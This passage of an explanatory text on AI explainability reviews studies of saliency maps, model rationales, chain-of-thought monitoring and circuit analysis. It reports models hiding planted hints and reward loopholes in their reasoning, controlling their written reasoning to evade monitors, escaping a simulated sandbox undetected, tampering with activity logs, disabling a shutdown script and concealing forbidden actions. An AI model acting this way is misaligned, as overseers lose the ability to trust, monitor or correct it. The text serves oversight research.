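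Developers often score maps by localisation, meaning how well the highlights fall on the object people have marked. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the correlation between these scores and human accuracy never exceeded 0.22. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger models do not reliably produce maps that score better on localisation.

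### Predicting and comparing models

Maps may be better suited to understanding a model than to judging a single label. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with machine learning experience two tasks that required understanding a model. In one, participants judged which of two models was more likely to be right about each image. Both models were meant to detect trains and buses, but one had learned from mislabelled data and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. In the other, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer.

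Participants saw maps either only during practice or throughout. The maps came from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or an artificial "oracle". SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. The oracle's highlights followed simple rules that largely gave away the correct answer.

| Map | Comparing models: practice only | Comparing models: throughout | Predicting blur: practice only | Predicting blur: throughout |
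|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

None of the maps made a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups were small and each average is uncertain by about 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, the oracle's weak results suggest that many readers cannot interpret highlights without instruction, however informative the highlights are.

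The participants' own descriptions of the models revealed more. Among people shown the oracle, 41.7% mentioned that one model mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 16.7% of those without maps. In the blur task, 83.3% of people without maps noticed that when the model's answer was "no train or bus", blurring the image didn't change it, compared with 12.5% of people with real maps. Some people with real maps instead proposed elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour, so the maps may have distracted them from a simple pattern in the outputs.

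Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, asked 166 technology graduates to estimate how accurate a classifier was on various categories. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Guided backpropagation had the best values on four of seven mathematical measures of map quality, yet it did not help people most. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the maps. Every participant saw a map, so the study cannot show whether any of the maps was better than none.

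Kares and colleagues also summarise two experiments from 2022. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues' framework for testing visual explanations on people, participants with Grad-CAM maps predicted outcomes better than chance. Colin and colleagues had people use maps to learn how a classifier behaves and then predict its answers. Grad-CAM maps improved people's predictions for one of three classifiers. According to Baer and colleagues, the maps that scored higher on faithfulness in this experiment were not consistently more useful, and were less useful on some datasets.

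### Highlighted words

Word highlights seem to have an advantage over image maps, because a word already has a meaning. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, tested whether word highlights help people resist bad advice. Seventy participants judged whether 25 short news items were true, saw an AI's verdict and then judged again. Yao chose the items so that the AI was wrong on 10 of them.

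When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its verdict ended up agreeing with it 60.7% of the time, compared with 61.4% for people who also saw SHAP highlights, a difference of one judgement out of 140. Confidence rose by 8.1 points on a 100-point scale with highlights and by 5.1 without them, while accuracy fell in both conditions. The fall is unsurprising, since participants' first judgements were right about 74% of the time and the AI only 60%, but the highlights did not help participants recognise that the AI was less accurate than they were.

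Changing the presentation may help a little. When participants revealed the highlights three at a time, they switched to the AI's wrong answer in 22.1% of cases instead of 32.9%. A warning that the model might fail on satire or unfamiliar events reduced final agreement with wrong advice from 58.6% to 52.1%, but it also reduced agreement with right advice from 94.3% to 87.6%. None of these differences was statistically significant in Yao's models.

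*HoT* (2025) found a similar weakness in highlights that language models add to link their reasoning to facts in the question. Readers checked answers about 15 seconds faster with the highlights. They accepted 84.5% of the right answers but identified only 54.8% of the wrong ones, and the highlights tended to make them believe an answer was right.

### When a map is the right tool

Saliency maps work best when the fault is that a model uses evidence from the wrong place, and the overseer knows which places are suspicious. In Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, the label depends only on the espresso, so anyone who knew the task would see that something was wrong if a map highlighted the baboon. A radiologist could likewise object if a map showed that a pneumonia detector relied on a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. In both cases, the proper and improper evidence are in different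 places, so the reader can spot the fault without knowing how the model processed either.

A saliency map helps only if people use it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) found that participants relied heavily on the model's predicted labels instead of the maps. The maps could reveal that a model was relying on the background of an image, but they did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples, a fault that has no particular location in the image.

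It also matters whether the user knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanations would expose a cue the user did not already suspect. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues without a visible outline, such as a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

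Saliency maps are easier to use on the hiring model if the auditor already suspects gender bias. The auditor can list words such as "women's", compute their attributions across thousands of CVs and pull out the applications in which they scored highest, without reading any heat maps. The replacement test from the chess club example would then show which of the high scores reflect a real effect on the decision. If the model penalised a style of writing more common among women, the attributions would be spread thinly over hundreds of ordinary words, and neither the word list nor the heat maps would be likely to reveal the bias.

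## Rationales written by the model itself

A rationale can describe how a piece of evidence counted for or against the output, which a saliency map does not show. Readers need no technical training to follow a rationale, and a user can usually get one by asking why. But the rationale comes from the model whose behaviour is in question.

### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If the hiring model writes "Reject" first and its reasons second, those reasons cannot have contributed to the decision. When it writes the reasons, its input is the CV, the word "Reject" and a request for an explanation, and it produces text that fits all three. Later steps of the computation can still access the internal activity that led to "Reject", but the model may not use that activity or report it accurately.

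A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer. A model that multiplies two long numbers step by step uses the intermediate results it has written, and a mistake in one of them usually carries through to the end. But the order alone does not prove that the reasoning mattered, because a model may already favour an answer after reading the question and then write several paragraphs leading up to it. An overseer who can edit the chain of thought can test for this by cutting it short or inserting an error, then letting the model finish. If the answer stays the same despite these edits, the reasoning probably did not produce it.

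Some products show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original. This summary comes after the reasoning, even though the reasoning came before the answer.

### Why training favours convincing reasons

A model first learns to explain decisions by predicting text that people wrote. A manager who turned down an applicant because she was a woman would rarely say so in writing, so the training text contains mostly respectable reasons for rejections.

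Later, developers reward the model for responses that human raters or other models prefer. Suppose the hiring model produces two rationales for the same rejection, one citing a lack of team leadership and the other citing the word "women's". The second is true, but a rater who sees only the CV and the rationales would almost certainly prefer the first. Training then makes rationales like the first more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, because raters can't reward a rationale for citing the true cause if they can't see what that cause was.

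Chains of thought are partly exempt from this pressure. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that score well. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), this training does not directly supervise the chain of thought and changes it only by favouring reasoning that leads to a high-scoring final answer. The chain may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

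The exemption lasts only as long as developers do not grade the chain of thought. If they penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, it could learn to stop writing them down while behaving as before. OpenAI aims to avoid such grading, but has disclosed that it accidentally graded some models' chains of thought. It found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

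### The planted-hint test

To measure whether a chain of thought names the real cause of an answer, researchers need a case in which they know the cause. They can create one by giving a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers A without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the second chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

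acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that changed to match the hint

Some answers would have changed anyway, so a careful test also estimates how often this happens.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the test with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the relevant cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

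They also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned the reward without a correct answer. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The test is also weak evidence about misbehaviour that takes many steps of planning, since a model can follow a hint without working anything out.

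### Monitoring the chain of thought

For many purposes, an overseer does not need a complete account of what caused an output. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, that sentence is enough to raise an alarm, even if the rest of its reasoning is misleading. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues therefore measure monitorability, roughly how well someone can detect a particular kind of behaviour from the evidence a model leaves. Usually another language model, called a monitor, reads this evidence and flags suspicious cases.

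*Monitoring Monitorability* reports tests in which monitors that read the model's chain of thought outperformed those that saw only its actions. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. The paper describes the leading models of the time as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

Such monitoring could fail even if developers don't change what they reward. A model might become able to do the relevant reasoning internally or to control what it writes. In March 2026, the second possibility looked fairly remote. OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined quickly with further training and longer reasoning.

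Later that year, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined models' ability to reason without writing and to control their chain of thought. Models reasoned better without writing after some changes to their architecture, and when their base model had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought, which makes the March result less reassuring. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

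The link with perplexity is awkward for developers because lowering perplexity is one of the main aims of the first stage of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. draganover calls on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models.

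The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that they had not expected some of these properties to weaken so fast.

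A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of AISI's figures. GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

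Without readable reasoning, overseers would have to rely on monitoring a model's actions. In another test, researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

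Chains of thought are still useful. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI caught agents trying to tamper with records of their own activity, and that the agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases. But OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the absence of suspicious reasoning when a plan would have taken dozens of actions over several hours than when a model has rejected a single CV.

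Researchers disagree about whether the decline is inevitable. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about that output. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model does not learn to evade one.

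The method improved monitorability in all three tested models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable in different ways, for instance because earlier training had rewarded the model for deceiving a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning was intact.

An output can be perfectly predictable from a chain of thought that omits its cause. "The applicant has never led a team, so I will reject the application" would score high on predictability even if the word "women's" in the application had caused the rejection.

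### What rationales do to readers

Monitors read far more rationales than people do, but people often have to make the final decision. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested how rationales affect that decision. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half the claims were false. Each participant judged 20 claims in one of five conditions.

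The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and the third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same passages. The fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw two explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
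|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | Not compared |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% | Not compared |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% without help. They took less than half as long with the explanation as with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation accepted its verdict 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. They would also have done slightly better overall by accepting every verdict without reading anything. An employer who compared only the average accuracy and times would miss these problems and choose the explanation.

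The participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they didn't notice a difference. When they did reject a wrong verdict, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave those same states for his death and burial. Newer models probably make such obvious mistakes less often. That would make their explanations more reliable on average, but it would also remove the clue that readers of a single explanation relied on most.

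*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examined explanations that argue for a false verdict. In the experiment, 1,192 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a five-point scale. After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half the participants saw only "true" or "false", and the rest also saw a reason written by GPT-3. Roughly half of the feedback was deceptive.

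Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict without an explanation. Neither trust in AI nor a high score on a test of reflective thinking reliably affected how much people were misled. People were misled less when an explanation's logic was bad, because this made it less credible. For example, one explanation supported a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour that Planned Parenthood had supposedly announced. A reader could notice that even a real bus tour would not prove that the organisation had announced an event with that name.

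Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about ordinary use. The researchers kept only the most coherent of several generated explanations, so the deceptive ones that participants saw were more polished than a typical output. At least one published example also has its labels reversed. It marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If many items contained errors like this, the "deceptive" explanations would have been persuasive partly because some of them were correct.

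Some professional decisions have no agreed correct answer. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that supports social enterprises, in which 72 experts and 156 non-experts screened 48 entries to a health competition. Some screeners worked alone, some received only GPT-4's recommendations, and some received the recommendations with a written rationale. On objective criteria, such as whether an entry was complete, the rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, such as the quality of the idea, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

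The extra agreement might mean that the rationales contained good arguments, or that people are easier to persuade when they have no firm standard of their own. Mouse-movement records give some support to the second explanation. Screeners who engaged more with the AI's negative recommendations on subjective criteria overruled it more often, particularly when they had a rationale to examine. Much of the agreement may have come from screeners who only glanced at the text.

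In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) show how common such glances can be. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Depending on the group, its suggestion came with no explanation, highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The paragraphs described which facts about the student had counted most rather than giving a language model's own reasons, but readers faced a similar task.

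In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. Their accuracy was similar to that of people in an earlier laboratory study, so they were not simply careless. In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, and participants generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them. Readers are therefore especially likely to leave an explanation unread when they and the AI have made the same error.

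Text was nevertheless the most persuasive format. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with a paragraph as with no explanation, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 21.7. The paragraphs did little to help inexperienced readers tell good advice from bad. People without experience of AI switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases when the AI was wrong and they were right. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Spillner and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory because they designed the study to answer other questions.

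### When a rationale is easy to check

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance when they make an AI's answer much easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of catching a mistake. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. Without an explanation, participants could check the AI's answer only by solving the maze themselves. With a highlighted path, they could see whether it crossed a wall. This saved a lot of work on hard mazes, where explanations reduced over-reliance. Higher pay for accuracy also reduced it.

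*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of earlier experiments. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not let the reader do this.

The fact-checking experiment fits this account. Participants had to read the passages to check ChatGPT's explanation, and those given both took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than those given only the passages. Since checking the explanation saved no time, people had little reason to do it. If a rationale instead pointed to one decisive sentence in a long contract, the reader could check that sentence in a few seconds. Such a rationale can still mislead if another clause overrides the one it cites, so it is most useful when a single piece of evidence settles the question.

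This defence of rationales works better for users than for auditors. Someone who wants to know whether an answer is right can accept a sound argument for it, even if the model reached the answer in some other way, but that argument is not enough for an auditor who wants to know why the model gave the answer. In the chess club example, a recruiter can confirm in a minute that the applicant has never led a team. To check whether the model rejected the applicant for that reason, an auditor needs altered CVs or access to the model's internals, and the rationale doesn't make either check easier.

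Another possible remedy is to show readers rationales for both sides. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this raised participants' accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had judged wrongly. It also lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly, because they no longer had a verdict to follow and the model could generate persuasive arguments for falsehoods. Participants mostly chose whichever side seemed stronger. Sometimes both explanations supported the same answer because the model had not produced an argument for the other side, which was a useful clue.

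If these rates stayed the same, opposing explanations would lead to better decisions overall only when the AI was right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time with the passages, but only 59.5% without them. Opposing explanations therefore make most sense when the AI is unreliable, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. They were no better than the passages alone at protecting people from ChatGPT's errors, so someone with time to read the evidence would gain little from them.

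An auditor could use the same technique on the hiring model by asking it to argue both for and against interviewing the applicant. If it argued both sides equally well, the auditor would have reason to doubt that the stated lack of leadership experience had determined its decision. But both arguments could easily discuss only her programming and leadership experience and leave out the chess club.

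## Circuit diagrams and feature lists

An auditor who cannot rely on the hiring model's written reasons can examine its activations instead. A feature list names the concepts active at one point in the computation. A circuit diagram, or attribution graph, also shows how they influence each other.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces a list

An activation in a large model may contain thousands of numbers, and one concept usually affects many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation as a sum of features. It first gives each feature j a strength:

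fⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · a + bⱼ)

Here a is the activation, and wⱼ and bⱼ are values that the SAE learns in training. The product wⱼ · a is large when the activation matches the pattern wⱼ, and negative results become zero. The SAE then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dⱼ is a feature's direction, with a fixed length, and c is a constant. Training adjusts the learned values to make this quantity small across a very large number of activations:

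‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation, and the second penalises it for using features. A larger λ produces shorter lists that describe the activation less accurately.

The features have no names at first. A researcher or a language model reads the passages in which a feature was strongest and proposes a label. For the hiring model, the list at the end of the line about the chess club might look like this, with invented strengths:

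| Feature label | Strength |
|---|---|
| Female-associated activities | 8.1 |
| Chess and board games | 6.4 |
| Clubs and societies | 5.6 |
| Items in a list | 1.2 |

The first row shows that the model represented the activity as associated with women. A competent model would probably do this whether or not it affected the decision, because reading the CV requires interpreting the word "women's".

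The list also leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which was once a great deal. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much worse a model's predictions became when the best SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's activations at a single layer. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An auditor who finds no suspicious feature in a list therefore has only weak evidence that the model is not using one.

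### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build attribution graphs. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the blocks of neurons, while keeping the attention heads. An SAE reconstructs the same activation it reads, but a transcoder reads a block's input and predicts its output. Each feature of the cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

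The substitute is imperfect, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they are studying. They run the original model, measure how much each block's real output differs from the transcoder's prediction, and add the difference back as an error node. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on the others. With these corrections, the substitute's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's. An error node has no incoming arrows because the method cannot trace what produced it.

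With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge from s to t = strength of s × weight connecting s to t

The edges into a feature and a constant add up to the input that determines the feature's strength. Suppose a feature in the hiring model that promotes the word "reject" receives 5 units from "poor fit for technical work", 3 from features for employment history and 2 from error nodes. Half of the input from these edges comes from the suspicious feature, and the fifth from error nodes is unexplained.

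The full graph is far too large to read, so software estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and deletes the least influential ones. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. Researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the calculation manageable but leaves out part of the model's reasoning. A graph could show that information about "women's" reached the position where the model wrote "reject", but not why the attention heads retrieved that word instead of the six years of programming work.

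### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) contains a well-known graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates a group of features for Texas, and "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups feed into features that promote "Austin". Another arrow runs from "Dallas" to the "Austin" features without passing through the Texas features, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

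To check this graph, a reader first needs to look at the passages each label is based on, to see whether the "Texas" features respond to Texas. The reader then needs to check how much of the influence comes from error nodes, and whether the manual grouping has hidden features that do something else. These checks don't establish that the original model works the way the substitute does. To test that, the reader has to change the original model's activations and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

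Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses its representation of the state to choose a capital. The experiment does not show how much the direct route from "Dallas" contributes, or that the graph contains every important step.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are mostly successes, so they make the method look more dependable than it was. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reported that each graph took a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words. It added that analysing thousands of words of reasoning would require a better method and perhaps AI help interpreting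 the results.

Graphs for the 5,085 alarms in the earlier monitoring example would take more than 15,000 hours at three hours each. AI agents can now do some of this work, so the 2025 figure is probably too high now. Even so, the method suits a few important cases much better than routine monitoring.

### A study with students

Some researchers have tried to make the graphs readable for people without specialist training. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) describe a web application that displays three analyses of the language model OLMo-2. One page shows heat maps of influential words, another compares a prompt with known types of task, and the third shows a circuit graph. A second AI model writes an explanation of each display.

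Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience with language models, spent about an hour with the application. They rated each page for clarity, ease of use and plausibility on a five-point scale and answered three multiple-choice questions about it. The circuit page and the task page received significantly better ratings than the heat maps. Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%.

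Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and suggest that the application lowered barriers to understanding. However, the correlation was 0.30, and with only 18 participants it needed to be about 0.47 to be significant. The questions were also so easy that scores had little room to differ. Every student also saw the written explanations, and they might have scored just as well with the graph alone.

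High ratings and scores like these do not show that anyone would make better decisions, and the study did not ask the students to make any. A student can identify the strongest feature in a graph and still not know whether the model's answer is right or how it would answer a different question. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the application describes features for "country-related information" in the early layers and "geographical knowledge" in the late ones, but those labels would fit equally well if the model were about to answer "Lyon".

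An automatic check verified 45 of the 46 claims that the written explanations made about the overall circuit graph. The check compares claims with the data behind the graph, so it can catch a misread number but not a graph that misrepresents the model. The AI that wrote the explanations also judges whether their less concrete claims are plausible. Eidt and Feldhus provide some evidence about the graphs themselves, since they found that disabling the identified features and paths changed the model's output much more than disabling random ones.

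### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

Overseers usually turn to a circuit diagram because a model has done something wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) tests whether circuits can account for such cases. Its circuits consist of parts of the original model, such as attention heads and the connections between them, rather than features in a substitute model. To test a circuit, researchers keep those parts running and replace the activity of everything else with uninformative values, such as averages over many prompts. If the circuit gives the same answers as the full model, they usually conclude that it explains the behaviour.

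One of the tasks uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, nearly always chooses the right name. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each circuit made the same choice as the model, separately for the model's right answers and its errors. Researchers had identified one circuit by hand, and three search programs had found the others.

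| Circuit | Model's right answers reproduced | Model's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The task allows only two answers, so whenever a circuit failed to reproduce an error, it gave the right name. The circuit found by hand did this on about 85% of the model's errors, so in those cases it showed how the model would have succeeded. An average score hides this almost completely because errors are rare. The model made only 225 errors on one set of 26,000 prompts, and at the rates in the table, the circuit would agree with the model on almost 99% of such a set.

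The rarity of errors does not alone explain why circuits reproduce them less often than right answers. Gemma 2, a newer model, gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the science questions used to find one of its circuits. With 1% of the model's connections, that circuit reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers on new questions and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of the gap arises because errors are often close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close right answers, several gaps on the science questions shrank, but those on the name task remained.

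One exception was a circuit for a programming task, which reproduced 69.4% of the errors and only 65.6% of the right answers. Zhang and colleagues also repaired the hand-found circuit by adding attention heads at 63 combinations of head and position. This raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. In one case, the added parts explained why the model chose "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

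These experiments used small models and did not test attribution graphs. In those graphs, error nodes make the substitute model match the original on the prompt under study, even when the original makes a mistake. But pruning could still remove the parts that caused the mistake, or those parts could lie in the error nodes. An auditor investigating a rare harmful action should therefore check that a circuit reproduces that action, because good agreement on ordinary behaviour is little evidence that it does.

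### Dead salmon

More fundamentally, interpretability methods can find convincing patterns where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

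*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its learned weights with random numbers. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could use the activations to predict this better than chance. This is possible because a random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a sentence with "terrible" in it produces different activations from one with "wonderful".

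The usual statistical correction would remove the chance correlations, but other false findings are harder to eliminate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments where SAEs found apparently interpretable features in random networks, and others where circuit searches produced many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. One reason is overdetermination, which means that a network has several routes to an answer, each sufficient by itself. If both routes from Dallas to Austin were sufficient, disabling either one would leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the disabled route played no part.

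The proposed remedy extends the randomisation check for saliency maps to other methods. Researchers keep only findings that are clearly stronger in the trained network than in a random one. To find where a pattern comes from, they can also compare the trained network with a version that has just one block randomised, or with a copy from early in training. In the hiring example, a feature that responds to "women's" might well appear in the random network too, because the word is in the input, but a path from that feature through "poor fit for technical work" to "reject" should not appear there.

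*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing this comparison with a random network a low bar, because a different explanation could still fit the trained network equally well. The Dallas experiment easily passes, since replacing one state's features with another's would be very unlikely to make a random network name the second state's capital.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

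In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of problems with measurable results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps and write long chains of thought. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what that component does.

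Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the clearest disappointment. Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, without knowing how accurate they needed to be to be useful. They had also predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better, which was mostly wrong. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommend that researchers who already know what they want to study collect examples of it instead.

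Simpler methods had also proved surprisingly effective. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and the team did not need a circuit diagram to fix this. They read the model's chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Nanda and colleagues do not dismiss complete reverse-engineering, and they recommend attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders to produce them.

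Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to concentrate on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives priority to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while recent models had carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, even without a complete theory of how it works.

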